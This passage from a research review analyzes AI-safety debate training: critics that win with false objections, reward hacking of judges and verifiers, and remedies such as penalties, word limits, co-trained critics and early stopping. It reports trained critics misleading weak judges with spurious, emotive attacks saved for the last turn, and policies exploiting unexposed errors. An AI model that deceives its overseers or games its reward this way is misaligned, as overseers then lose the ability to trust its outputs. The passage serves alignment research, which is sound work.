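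The accuracy measure also checks only final answers, so a solution in which two mistakes cancel out counts as correct. Such a solution can earn full reward both from the judge and under RLVR. The policy could thus become more accurate while still learning flawed arguments. This matters most for tasks such as proofs, where the goal is a sound argument.

The researchers only partly analyzed the learned behaviors, using some automation, and say they don't fully understand which forms of reward hacking the critic prevents. They also can't explain why accuracy levels off below the RLVR result.

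In their companion post, Kenton and colleagues give a broader reason for using debate. They worry that a model rewarded for exploiting mistakes in its supervision may learn that the ends justify the means and behave badly in other situations too. Their experiments did not test this or include tasks without definite answers. For those tasks, the post suggests using a stronger model, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth.

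### A policy outside the debate

In all the DeepMind critic runs described above, Alice and Bob are the same model. In *Reward Design for Justifiable Sequential Decision-Making*, Sukovic and Radanovic (2024) instead trained a policy that takes no part in the debate. The policy chooses treatments for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It isn't a language model, and it learned from the hospital records of 18,585 patients.

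At each step, the policy picks one of 25 combinations of intravenous fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. One debater argues for this treatment, and another argues for the choice of a baseline policy that was rewarded only for patients' outcomes. The debaters take turns revealing facts about the patient, six out of 44 in total. The judge, a small neural network, sees only those six facts and scores both treatments. The policy's reward is

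(1 − λ) · rₑ + λ · r_d.

Here rₑ depends on the patient's survival and organ function. The debate reward r_d is 5 if the judge prefers the policy's treatment, −5 if it prefers the baseline's, and 0 for a tie. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the debate counts. (It is unrelated to the optimization strength λ used earlier.)

No doctors judged these debates. The researchers trained the judge on the assumption that the treatment a clinician actually gave is always better than a randomly chosen alternative. When shown six random facts, the judge picked the clinician's treatment 65% of the time. When a trained debater arguing for that treatment chose the facts, the rate rose to nearly 90%.

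The researchers then trained opponents to mislead the judge and let them choose three of the six facts. The judge's accuracy stayed at about 85% when the original debater had trained against an opponent. It fell to 38% when that debater had trained alone.

The judge strongly favored the policy's treatments over the baseline's, and estimated patient outcomes were hardly worse. Even a policy trained only on the debate reward performed competitively. Although the judge saw only a few facts, policies trained on its verdicts ranked the clinicians' treatments above random alternatives about as often as policies trained with a judge that saw all 44. However, Sukovic and Radanovic found a trade-off between outcomes and the judge's approval, so the choice of λ matters.

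The study shows that a debate can supply the reward for a separate policy, but it provides little evidence about errors that debaters fail to expose. The policy only chooses among 25 treatments, so it can't write a misleading explanation. The researchers tested the judge's accuracy on treatments from the records, not on those the trained policy preferred, where any exploitation of the judge would appear. They also estimated outcomes from past records instead of treating patients.

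Elasky and colleagues worked with language models but didn't train any on the verdicts. They warn that better reward labels don't guarantee that a policy will improve or stay robust. Most of the benefit in their tests came from the critic's opening statement. They leave open whether training on critiques alone or on full debates would produce a better policy.

In preliminary DeepMind runs, debate with a frozen critic did no better than a judge alone. I infer from this that a separately trained language model would probably need a critic that keeps learning alongside it, but the DeepMind runs used a different set-up.

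## Critics that win with false objections

A critic that keeps learning may learn to make spurious critiques instead of finding real flaws. It earns reward whenever the judge rejects an answer, so a spurious critique that the judge believes earns the same reward as a sound one. When spurious critiques succeed often, the policy's reward depends less on whether an answer is right and more on how hard the answer is to attack.

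### A better policy and a worse judge

Wells and colleagues saw critics win with false objections when they trained Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct as both proposer and critic in debates over the harder problems in MATH, a standard set of competition questions. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, in some runs and an untrained copy of the debaters' own model in others.

In the two-turn debates, the proposer gives a solution and the critic responds. Four-turn debates add a rebuttal from the proposer and a closing statement from the critic. For comparison, the researchers trained two proposers without a critic, one on the judge's verdicts and one on the known answers (RLVR). The published curves come from one random seed.

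The proposer became more accurate on held-out problems in every run. With the Llama judge, both kinds of debate ended up between training on the judge alone and RLVR, as the researchers had expected. With the Qwen judge, the methods were hard to tell apart, probably because that judge could classify solutions almost perfectly from the start.

But in the four-turn run with the Llama judge, the verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge shifted the same way, but more slowly and less severely. The transcripts show that this happened because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language, for instance by insisting that it fell short of a complete proof. In the four-turn debates, the critic often agreed with the solution at first, then called it incorrect in its closing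 statement.

Wells and colleagues caution against drawing strong conclusions from the accuracy gains, because they were hoping for a positive result and put more work into the debate prompts than into the judge-only prompts. Kenton and colleagues add that the starting model could already solve most of these problems, and suspect that this is why Wells and colleagues capped its reasoning at 768 tokens. Some of the improvement may therefore come from learning to finish within the cap.

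### When correct answers keep their advantage

The policy can improve while the judge gets worse because the policy learns only from differences in reward between answers to the same question. Wells and colleagues ran eight debates per question and subtracted the average reward of the eight proposals from each proposal's reward, which cancels any loss that false objections impose equally on all eight.

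The table applies the reweighting formula to a hypothetical policy that starts out 60% accurate. Without false objections, the judge accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones.

| Effect of false objections | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Exposure rate | Judge's accuracy before training | Policy's accuracy at λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 20% | 80% | 86% | 98% |
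| Both rates fall by 15 points | 75% | 5% | 95% | 83% | 98% |
| Judge withdraws 80% of its acceptances | 18% | 4% | 96% | 49% | 75% |
| Judge rejects everything | 0% | 0% | 100% | 40% | 60% |

If false objections take 15 points from every answer, training is unaffected. If they instead overturn a fixed share of acceptances, correct answers still earn more reward than incorrect ones, but the difference shrinks from 0.7 to 0.14. Training then needs five times the optimization strength to reach the same accuracy. The exposure rate rises with each row of the table while the reward becomes less useful, so developers should read it together with the share of correct answers that the judge rejects.

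In the third row, the judge's accuracy would fall further, from 49% to 37%, after the policy reached 75%, even if the judge didn't change. A judge that rejects most correct answers makes more mistakes when more answers are correct. This effect can't fully explain the result from Wells and colleagues, because they measured the rejection rate for correct answers separately, and it rose.

Small differences in reward are also harder to learn from. Suppose the judge gives one verdict per debate and accepts only 5% of correct answers and 1% of wrong ones. In a group of four correct and four wrong proposals, it rejects all eight 78% of the time. All eight then receive the same reward, so the policy learns nothing from that group.

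When false objections usually win, the critic also has little incentive to find real flaws. If a false objection wins 95% of debates and a proven flaw wins 99%, finding the flaw raises the critic's win rate by only four percentage points. A critic trained this way may never learn to find the subtle errors that debate is meant to expose.

### When training favors answers that are hard to attack

False objections do more damage when some answers are easier to attack than others. Let s(a) be the probability that the judge would accept answer a if the critic raised no false objection, and f(a) the probability that a false objection changes the judge's mind. The expected reward is then

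r(a) = s(a) · (1 − f(a)).

Suppose a company asks which of two database designs to adopt. One answer correctly recommends a design and supports the choice with specific estimates. Without false objections, the judge would accept it 90% of the time. But a critic can dispute each estimate, and false objections succeed 60% of the time, so the answer earns a reward of 0.36. A vaguer answer says that the choice depends on future demand and advises the company to monitor it. The judge would accept this answer 60% of the time without false objections, which succeed 20% of the time, so it earns 0.48. At λ = 20, training multiplies the odds of the vague answer relative to the precise one by 11. Without false objections, training would instead multiply the odds of the precise answer relative to the vague one by about 400.

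The same pressure could favor narrow answers, which address only the part of a question that is easiest to defend, or defensive ones, which are filled with caveats. It could even favor wrong answers. Suppose the critic has a 5% chance of winning with a false objection at each step of a solution. A correct solution with 20 steps survives 36% of the time. A wrong solution with five steps survives false objections 77% of the time, and if the critic also misses its real flaw 60% of the time, it survives 46% of the time overall, more often than the correct one.

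This prediction comes from putting invented numbers into the formula. Neither Wells and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues report a drift toward vague, narrow or defensive answers. Their experiments gave such a drift little chance to appear, since a mathematics problem requires a definite final answer and a vague one is wrong. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to have more trouble telling persuasive arguments from sound ones on subjective tasks, where the answer can't be checked by calculation.

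One of their debates shows how a correct solution can give a critic something to attack. The problem was to find every x for which log₂x, 1 + log₄x and log₈4x are consecutive terms of a geometric sequence. Alice correctly answered 64 and 1/4. She used the rule that the square of the middle term equals the product of the other two, but said that it applied only if the first term wasn't zero, and checked the zero case separately. The check was unnecessary, because a geometric sequence that starts with zero also satisfies the rule. Bob used it to accuse her of contradicting herself. The judge worked through the algebra and dismissed his objection.

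Bob might have done better to quibble that some textbooks don't allow a geometric sequence to have a ratio of zero, since the terms for x = 1/4 are −2, 0 and 0. An answer that stated its definition would have been safer from this objection, so the pressure to be defensive can also make answers clearer.

In the main DeepMind runs, Bob's quibbles about problem wording sometimes won a few of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. A complaint about the question applies equally to every answer based on the same reading of it, so it is close to the harmless case in which every answer loses equally.

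### Why critics learn to do this

Wells and colleagues think the spurious critiques arise mainly because, under their rules, the critic gains nothing by being honest and has the last word.

The DeepMind runs support the first explanation. One prompt told Bob to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions and never misleads the judge. Another told him to present the strongest possible evidence against Alice. After training, Bob behaved the same way under both prompts, because his reward was higher whenever the judge rejected Alice's answer. Elasky and colleagues instead used a non-adversarial form of debate, in which the critic could agree with the proposer.

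The judge can't always make up for a dishonest critic. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) points out that judging a critique can be difficult, and that a critique of the critique may help. In a four-turn debate, the proposer's rebuttal could be that second critique. But if the critic first agrees with the solution and saves its attack for the last turn, the proposer has nothing to rebut during its own turn and no chance to reply afterward.

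Even in a two-turn debate, the critic can tailor its objection to a solution that the proposer can no longer change. Kenton and colleagues consider this a clear advantage for the critic, since the proposer has to write a solution that will withstand any objection the critic might raise.

Giving Alice the last word means that she, rather than Bob, can exploit it. In DeepMind's three-turn runs with a weakened judge, she used her rebuttals to attack Bob in bold type and capitals. The judge still performed better than in two-turn debates, which suggests that the order of turns matters. Wells and colleagues ran no comparison that separates the effect of the last word from the effect of the critic's reward.

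### Word limits and their cost

In early DeepMind runs without a word limit, Bob's critiques became much longer and he won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues attribute this to the judge's bias toward long responses. Alice's accuracy collapsed, but the proposer's accuracy in the runs by Wells and colleagues did not.

Why the outcomes differed is unclear. Wells and colleagues used a 768-token cap, which also limited their critic to somewhat under 600 words, and MATH was an easier test for their model. If the DeepMind critic won nearly every debate, Alice would have received almost no useful reward. Because Alice and Bob shared weights, training Bob could also have interfered with Alice's mathematics.

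Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words stabilized the DeepMind runs, with similar accuracy at each. The limits apply only to what Bob shows the judge, so he can still reason privately at length. At 150 words he became more aggressive, used more bold type and occasionally dominated the debate, although Alice's accuracy did not fall. Kenton and colleagues now believe that training on debate will produce a critic that exploits the judge unless developers restrict the players.

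A word limit may leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle error, which can shift the work of proving it from a strong critic to a weak judge. In the earlier debate about the smallest value of E · F, Bob used his 100 words to state, without proof, that the cubic had only one real root. The judge needed a long calculation to confirm that he was right. A judge limited to fifty words and no private reasoning could not have done that calculation.

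The critic's word limit also creates an imbalance, since Alice's solutions have no such limit. If some errors take 300 words to explain, a critic with 150 words can't expose them reliably, and training will favor solutions that contain them. Kenton and colleagues didn't measure how often this happens.

### Whether the critic has to be honest

Researchers disagree about whether a run that improves the policy but misleads the judge is a success. Kenton and colleagues evaluate debate by Alice's first answer, the only part developers keep. A critic, Bob, who attacks everything sets a high standard for that answer, because it must convince the judge despite his attacks. Their runs with a weakened judge support this view, since Alice reached about the same accuracy even when a prompt told Bob to mislead the judge.

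*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* uses a different standard: better debaters should lead the judge to more accurate verdicts, so a critic that wins by bluffing fails. Wells and colleagues fall in between. They accept that spurious critiques might be tolerable if the proposals are all that matter, but they call the critic's incentives an important flaw and say the critic's exploitation of the judge may be their most important finding.

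One argument for keeping critics honest comes from Kenton and colleagues' worry that a model rewarded for exploiting its supervision will behave badly elsewhere. In their runs, the model that developers would deploy as Alice is also trained as Bob, and as Bob it earns reward for misleading the judge. Discarding Bob's critiques after training doesn't remove what the shared weights learned from producing them. Nobody has tested whether this affects Alice's behavior in other situations. The concern is weaker when the policy and critic are separate models, because developers can discard the critic after training.

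A critic's honesty also matters if developers want to use debates after training. Kenton and colleagues suggest that developers could occasionally run a full debate on a deployed model to catch undesirable behavior. A critic that objects to everything would then raise constant false alarms, even if it had helped train the policy.

The two sides disagree less about what to do next. Kenton and colleagues admit that Bob's behavior "does not necessarily inspire confidence" and want to reduce it. They are still willing to accept some dishonesty in exchange for better answers, but so far the evidence that this works comes from mathematics, where an answer can't become vaguer and still be right.

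## Strengthening the critic and changing the debate

Developers worried about unexposed errors can strengthen the critic, ask for more critiques, let the proposer reply, or change each player's reward. The most demanding option is to train the critic alongside the policy, and published results conflict on whether that is necessary.

### Why a fixed critic might not be enough

A fixed critic misses the same kinds of flaws throughout training, which gives the policy time to find them. If the critic is also trained, it can learn to catch these flaws once the policy begins to exploit them.

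In one version of the earlier invented example, 1% of the starting model's answers contain unexposed errors and receive a reward of 1.0, while correct answers receive 0.9. At λ = 20, these errors make up 11% of answers, so a critic that is still being trained sees them eleven times as often as it did at the start and benefits more from exposing them. If the critic learns to expose them and their reward drops to 0.2, increasing λ by another 5 raises accuracy from 89.0% to 99.6%. With a fixed critic, the same increase lowers accuracy to 83.1%.

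Some evidence comes from verifiers, models that score answers without debating them. *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, a 2026 paper on training a generator and a verifier together, compared updating both models with freezing the verifier. Freezing it lowered performance on all five benchmarks, and the frozen verifier judged answers wrongly more often as training went on. The generator kept improving while the verifier did not, so these errors may have come from answers becoming too hard to judge rather than from the generator exploiting the verifier, deliberately or accidentally.

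A fixed verifier can also hold up well if it is strong enough. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared two verifiers that checked medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria. Before training, the weaker one, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with a reference panel of models on 76–82% of judgments, and the stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, on 92%. Training against the stronger verifier led to less exploitation, but the panel still rejected 15–28% of the criteria that verifier newly credited during training. This share showed no upward trend. Debate, however, is meant for the harder case in which the policy is stronger than its supervisor.

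### Nested best-of-n

Arcadia Alignment tested the value of a stronger critic without training any model. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Each question took about 52,500 model calls and cost roughly $500. The judge, Qwen3.6-35B, answered "yes" or "no" to whether the solution was correct, and the score was its probability of answering "yes".

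They then calculated what best-of-n would select from this pool. Suppose the pool has N solutions, ranked so that the highest-scoring one has rank N. If best-of-n draws n of them at random, with replacement, the solution with rank k wins with probability

(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

The first term is the probability that no drawn solution ranks above k, and the second is the probability that every drawn solution ranks below k. With N = 50 and n = 10, the top solution wins 18.3% of the time instead of 2%, and the winner comes from the top ten 89% of the time. Because the formula reuses the same pool, the researchers could vary n without generating new solutions.

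For the critic, they reversed the ranking, so that critiques with a lower judge score were more likely to win, and called the number of draws m. The procedure works from the inside out:

1. For each solution, weight the 50 critiques by their probability of winning a best-of-m selection.
2. Average the judge's scores with those weights to give the solution a new score.
3. Rank the solutions by their new scores and apply the formula with n draws.
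4. Add up the selection probabilities of the correct solutions to get the policy's accuracy.

The 28 questions came from LiveCodeBench, the puzzle benchmark ARC-AGI-1, and miniF2F. For miniF2F, the model had to prove theorems in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet solved sometimes, but no more than 60% of the time.

When the judge scored solutions without a critic, stronger selection raised accuracy by about 20 points on ARC-AGI-1. On LiveCodeBench, it produced solutions that won more often but were correct less often. Adding a critic removed this effect and generally improved accuracy. On LiveCodeBench and ARC-AGI-1, debate also beat a proposer with a larger reasoning budget and no critic, so extra text alone does not explain the gain there. On the Lean problems, the larger budget worked better than debate.

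Optimizing the critic by selecting the most damaging of ten critiques gave about the same policy accuracy, on average, as using its ordinary output. Stronger critiques did help on the five programming problems where they contained counterexamples. Results were similar with other debaters and judges, and with 30 questions chosen at random from those that Sonnet solved only some of the time. Letting the judge reason before answering also made little difference.

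This is only weak evidence that a stronger critic has no value. Estimates under heavy selection are noisy because they rely on a few critiques, and light selection by the proposer leaves the critic little to improve. Arcadia Alignment concluded that it could not tell from its data whether optimizing the critic was useful, unnecessary or harmful. Optimizing the critic might help only after the policy starts to exploit the ordinary critic.

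### Many critiques or the strongest one

A follow-up comment on Arcadia Alignment's post separates two uses of extra critiques: averaging the judge's scores over several ordinary critiques, and selecting the critique that lowers the score most. Averaging had a large effect, while adversarial selection had little effect except on LiveCodeBench when the debate included rebuttals.

The two methods can favor different solutions. In the table, which uses invented scores, four critiques attack each solution.

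| Case | Solution | Judge's score after each critique | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bluff succeeds once | Correct | 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.20 |
| | Wrong | 0.6, 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| One critique finds the flaw | Correct | 0.7, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.65 | 0.60 |
| | Wrong | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.0 | 0.68 | 0.00 |

Averaging the judge's scores across critiques selects the correct solution when the problem is a bluff that happens to convince the judge, while using the lowest score selects it when only one critique in four finds the real flaw in the incorrect solution. Selecting the strongest critique therefore helps only if real flaws lower the judge's score more than bluffs do.

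The main results already included much of the benefit of averaging, because the score with an unoptimized critic is an average over the pool of critiques. They show that many ordinary critiques do about as well as the most damaging ones, but not that a single ordinary critique would be enough.

Averaging may also matter less in training than in best-of-n, because training over many steps already evens out much of the randomness in which critique a solution receives. Averaging cannot expose an error that the critic always misses.

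### The conflict with DeepMind's result

Kenton and colleagues report that preliminary debates with frozen critics did about as well as, or worse than, training on the judge alone. They conclude that training Bob together with Alice is essential. Arcadia Alignment found that a critic helped without any optimization, so the two findings conflict on whether a fixed critic can help.

DeepMind reports its result in a single sentence, without curves or accuracies. The researchers called the frozen critics through an API, so these models may have differed from the trained Bob in other ways besides being frozen. The table compares Arcadia Alignment's experiment with DeepMind's main runs because DeepMind doesn't describe the preliminary ones in detail.

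| | Arcadia Alignment | Kenton and colleagues | Why it could matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization | Selection among 50 existing solutions to each question | Many training steps on many questions | Training can spread a trick from one question to others |
| Critiques per solution | A pool of 50 | One | A single critique gives a noisier reward |
| Stronger critic | The most damaging of ten existing critiques | A critic that learns | Selection can't add a skill the critic lacks |
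| Judge | One-word answer in the main tests | Long written reasoning | A judge that checks less has more to gain from any critic |
| Model weights | Never change | Shared by policy and critic | Practice at criticism could improve the solutions |

*Wrong the Same Way* (2026) provides evidence for the first explanation. It studied models trained against automatic checkers that sometimes accept wrong answers. Reward hacking increased when the checker made the same error across many questions, but not when each question had its own copy of the model. Nested best-of-n resembles using separate copies, because what succeeds on one question doesn't affect the others. It could therefore miss the kind of failure that makes a fixed critic inadequate in training.

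The last row raises a different possibility, that training Bob helps Alice without making the debates any better. In *V1* (2026), one model learned both to write programs and to compare pairs of them. The reward for writing programs came from ground-truth tests, not from the model's comparisons, but training on both tasks still produced better programs than training on writing alone. If the same happens in debate, freezing Bob deprives Alice of useful practice as well as a stronger opponent.

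An experiment that settled the matter would use one starting model, one judge and one set of questions, and would give Alice's solutions the same learning rate and number of updates in every run. It would compare five sources of reward:

1. the judge alone;
2. the judge with a frozen copy of the starting model as critic, one critique per solution;
3. the same frozen critic, with the reward averaged over many critiques;
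4. a critic that trains alongside Alice with separate weights;
5. the frozen critic again, while Alice's own weights also train on writing critiques that never affect her reward.

The fourth run would isolate the value of a critic that adapts, and the fifth would isolate the value of practice at criticism. Each would need several random seeds and enough steps to take the judge-only run well past its peak. The researchers should report exposure rates and rejections of correct answers as well as policy accuracy. Running nested best-of-n on the same model would show whether this method, which takes less compute, predicts the outcome of training.

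A sixth run could train Bob for a while and then freeze him. In one DeepMind run, Bob showed no clear improvement after the first quarter of training. If a critic frozen at that point protects Alice as well as one that keeps learning, developers could save much of the compute used to train the critic.

### Whether a rebuttal helps

A rebuttal lets the proposer expose a false objection but also defend a wrong answer again. The measured effect of rebuttals differs between studies.

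| Study | Setting | Effect of adding a rebuttal |
|---|---|---|
| Kenton and colleagues | Training, weakened judge | More stable verdicts and higher policy accuracy |
| Kenton and colleagues | Preliminary training runs, standard judge | No advantage |
| Arcadia Alignment | Best-of-n, code and ARC-AGI-1 | Higher policy accuracy |
| Arcadia Alignment | Best-of-n, Lean proofs | Lower policy accuracy |
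| Elasky and colleagues | No training or selection | No measurable change in verdicts |

With the weakened judge, the rebuttal raised Alice's accuracy almost to the level she reached with the standard judge and no rebuttal. This happened even though a three-turn debate uses only about a third of the questions to train the solution, compared with half in a two-turn debate.

Kenton and colleagues also noticed that the weakened judge's MCC started lower but declined about as fast as the standard judge's did without a rebuttal. They suggest that the rate of decline may matter more to final accuracy than the starting level. They think a rebuttal didn't help the standard judge because the critique had already kept its verdicts stable.

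On Lean proofs, rebuttals made the proposer win more often, but its selected proofs were less often correct. The prompt forbade the proposer to concede and suggested defenses such as stating the exact form of a disputed lemma. A judge that can't run Lean may not be able to tell whether such a claim is true. On code, a proposer can trace a small input in steps that the judge can follow. Arcadia Alignment didn't test whether this difference explains the Lean result.

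Elasky and colleagues compared full debates with debates that stopped after the opening statements. In the three model pairs where debate helped, the two versions led to the same verdict 94–99% of the time. In the other two pairs, neither version helped, but rebuttals seem to have made the judges check more. For gpt-oss-20B, the judge did its own verification in 31% of sampled correct verdicts with rebuttals and 16% without. For Qwen3-4B, the figures were 53% and 25%.

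These null results don't contradict the DeepMind runs, because Elasky and colleagues used a critic that could agree with the proposer, which left fewer false objections to rebut. Training Bob to win produces many more false objections. Elasky and colleagues also limit their conclusion to verdicts without training, since a rebuttal that rarely changes a verdict could still change what a policy learns.

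### Penalties for false objections

The simplest way to discourage spurious critiques is to penalize the critic when the proposer shows that an objection is false. Whether the penalty works depends on how well the judge can tell false objections from sound ones.

Suppose the critic scores 1 for a winning objection, 0 for conceding, and −c for an objection the judge rules false. If a false objection wins 30% of the time and the judge rules it false 50% of the time, its average score is 0.3 − 0.5c, so the critic does better by conceding once c exceeds 0.6. If a sound objection wins 50% of the time and the judge wrongly rules it false 40% of the time, its average score is 0.5 − 0.4c, which stays positive until c reaches 1.25. Any penalty between 0.6 and 1.25 therefore deters false objections without deterring sound ones.

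With a worse judge, there may be no fine that deters false objections without also deterring sound ones. If false objections win 60% of the time and incur the fine 20% of the time, the fine c must exceed 3 to deter them. If sound objections also win 60% of the time but incur the fine 25% of the time, the critic stops making them once c exceeds 2.4, so raising the fine would remove the sound objections first. If the proposer gained from the critic's loss, the fine would also give it a reason to call every objection false.

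An outside check, where available, avoids this difficulty. In *RLAC* (2025), a generator writes biographies or programs, and a critic names one specific way the output probably fails, such as a wrong date or a failing test case. A separate validator then checks that claim. If the failure is real, the critic earns 1 and the generator 0. Otherwise the rewards are reversed, so the critic gains nothing from a persuasive but false objection.

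*RLAC* reports that training Qwen3-8B with a critic that also learns raised the share of correct facts in its eight-sentence biographies from 65.3% to 88.9%. Checking every fact during training gave 86.7% and needed 5.7 times as many validator calls. Using a learned reward model without a critic gave 72.3%. The paper also reports that critics that learn are more effective than fixed ones.

The result supports joint training under favorable conditions. The validator compares facts with Wikipedia or runs a program, so the critic only has to find a likely error, not persuade a weak judge that it is real. Developers often have no such validator for the open-ended tasks that debate is meant to supervise.

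### Final statements, draws and several critics

Simultaneous final statements would prevent the critic from seeing the proposer's last turn before writing its own. But the critic could still praise a solution at first and attack it at the end, as happened in the four-turn training runs on MATH, and the proposer would have no chance to answer the new attack. A rule against new objections in the final statement would address this directly, if the judge enforced it.

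Elasky and colleagues used a related design. Their debaters spoke simultaneously in each round, and the critic had to agree or disagree with the answer before the speeches began and couldn't switch sides. But the critic was not rewarded for winning. In the discussion of their companion post, they accepted that their debate was not adversarial and said they still wanted to test zero-sum and mixed-sum versions under optimization. Their results therefore don't show whether simultaneous speech would restrain a critic trained to win.

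Allowing draws could let a critic avoid attacking an answer that it rates as correct. In preliminary runs, however, Kenton and colleagues found that debates with draws did about as well as the judge alone, or worse. They don't explain this result, but it may be because draws weaken the reward. If conceding guarantees a draw, and a draw gives each player 0.5, the critic scores higher on average by conceding whenever an attack would win less than half the time. An answer with a hard-to-expose error would then often get the same 0.5 as a correct answer.

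Using several different critics addresses blind spots more directly. If training draws one of three critics at random for each solution, an error that only one of them misses earns full reward about a third of the time instead of always. The critics need different weaknesses, though, and three critics made by prompting the same model differently may share most of theirs.

The effect of using several critics also depends on how developers combine their results. If each critic has an independent 20% chance of defeating a correct answer with a false objection, and one successful objection is enough to reject it, three critics reject 48.8% of correct answers. If the policy instead receives the average reward from three separate debates, a correct answer's expected loss of reward stays at 20%. Averaging preserves more of the reward for correct answers, but a flawed answer also keeps part of its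 reward when only one critic finds the error.

*Wrong the Same Way* suggests choosing critics by the kind of errors they remove as well as the number. Two patches to its checkers removed the same number of errors, but the resulting policies differed by up to 38 percentage points in true accuracy. A critic that catches a trick usable on every question may be more useful than one that catches the same number of unrelated mistakes. None of the debate-training experiments described here has used a mixed group of critics.

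### Verifiers that learn alongside generators

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, addressed false criticism differently, by rewarding its answer-checking model for accurate judgments instead of for rejecting answers. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that writes mathematical proofs and a verifier that lists their flaws. The verifier scores each proof 0 if it has a fatal error, 0.5 if it has a minor error or omits details, and 1 if it is complete.

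The researchers collected 17,503 competition problems, and mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs. The verifier's initial reward was

1 − |s′ − s|,

where s′ is its score for a proof and s is the expert's. It earned nothing if it broke the required format.

The verifier could earn this reward by correctly scoring a flawed proof as 0 while inventing the flaws it listed. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts rate the verifier's analyses and trained a meta-verifier to predict those ratings. The meta-verifier checks whether the listed flaws exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's original reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an invented flaw could cancel the benefit of a correct score.

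On held-out proofs, the average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier measured this quality after supplying part of the reward, so some of the gain could come from analyses that earn higher ratings without being more truthful.

The generator writes a proof and then assesses it. Its reward is

0.76 · R_Y + 0.24 · R_Z,

provided that the format is correct. R_Y is the verifier's score for the proof. R_Z combines how closely the generator's own score matches the verifier's with the meta-verifier's rating of the self-assessment. A generator that admits a fatal flaw can earn 0.24, while one that calls the same proof perfect earns 0. A complete proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. Honesty about a failure thus pays something, but much less than fixing it.

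Training alternates between the verifier and the generator. In each iteration, the researchers first improve the verifier, then start the generator from the verifier's weights and train it against the verifier's scores. The next verifier starts from a model that combines both skills. The verifier therefore stays fixed while each generator trains, but it can learn from the generator's new proofs before the next round.

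New proofs need new labels, which experts can't supply indefinitely. In the last two iterations, an automatic procedure replaced them:

1. The verifier analyzes each proof n times.
2. When an analysis reports a flaw, m meta-verifications vote on whether the flaw is real.
3. If at least k confirmed analyses give the lowest score found, the proof receives that score.
4. If no analysis reports a confirmed flaw, the proof receives a 1.
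5. The procedure otherwise discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

Repeated analyses help only with flaws that the verifier sometimes catches. If it never catches a certain kind of flaw, every analysis passes the proof, the procedure labels the proof correct, and the next verifier learns to accept proofs with that flaw. Shao and colleagues report good agreement with experts in quality checks, but those checks could miss a blind spot that affects few proofs.

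The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded the proofs. For each problem, the model started with 64 proofs, analyzed each one 64 times and revised the best for up to 16 rounds. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 analyses, and on the others it usually identified real flaws in its own proofs.

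This shows that a verifier can remain useful while a generator trains against its scores. It doesn't show how much the alternation contributed, because Shao and colleagues report no comparison with a fixed verifier. The method also began with expert labels and a task whose standards experts largely agree on, and a debate critic trained only on a weak judge's verdicts has neither advantage.

Joint training can fail in ways that a fixed verifier avoids. *V1* describes an "empty solution loop", in which the verifier learns from pairs of wrong programs. Because the same model writes and verifies the programs, it can earn easy reward as verifier by writing empty programs and correctly rejecting them. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes the opposite problem, in which a model that scores its own answers can raise its reward by becoming more lenient. Its method counters this by continuing to train the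 verifier on labelled examples and penalizing approvals of items that the answer fails.

Debate's constant-sum reward removes that incentive for leniency but creates an incentive to raise false objections. Labelled examples could limit both problems if developers can get labels for at least some of the tasks.

*CoVerRL* (2026) tries to do without labels. The generator answers each question several times, and the verifier learns to distinguish the majority answer from the minority ones. In its experiments, the verifier became more accurate during training and helped filter out wrong answers that the generator gave consistently. With Llama-3.2-3B, more than 90% of the rewards in each role remained correct. The method still starts from the model's own consensus, so it offers the least protection when most answers share a mistake that the verifier has not learned to recognize.

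## Constraining and auditing the policy

A stronger critic makes the reward more accurate. Developers can also limit how far they optimize the policy for the reward, or check its answers with methods they don't use in training.

### Penalties and early stopping

A penalty for leaving the starting model limits how common any kind of answer can become. Suppose unexposed errors make up a share p of the starting model's answers to a question and a share q of the trained policy's answers. The KL divergence between the two models is then at least

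q · log(q/p) + (1 − q) · log((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

Raising the share of errors from 1% to 10% takes a divergence of at least 0.14, using natural logarithms. A developer who kept the divergence below 0.14 on every question could therefore be sure of preventing such an increase.

The same formula applies to correct answers, and raising their share from 60% to 85% takes a divergence of at least 0.15. A cap that allows this improvement also allows a tenfold increase in unexposed errors, because the penalty restricts how far the policy moves but not in which direction. Even an error that the starting model makes once in a million answers can come to appear in every answer at a divergence of 13.8, which is less than 0.03 per token in a 500-token answer.

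Early stopping has a similar effect and also leaves many unexposed errors. In the earlier example where 10% of answers contain unexposed errors that earn 1.0, accuracy peaks at 78.2%. By then, unexposed errors have grown from 10% to 19% of all answers, and the exposure rate has dropped from 75% to about 13%. A developer who stopped at that point would have the most accurate policy available, but the debaters would fail to expose most of its remaining errors.

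Finding that moment requires checking whether answers are correct, because the reward keeps rising after accuracy peaks. Experts could mark a sample of answers at each checkpoint (a saved version of the policy). To detect a fall from 78% to 69% at two standard errors, they would need to mark nearly 200 answers per checkpoint. Detecting a two-point fall from the DeepMind judge-only peak of 72.6% would take about 4,000. On the tasks that debate is meant for, experts may not be able to mark answers reliably.

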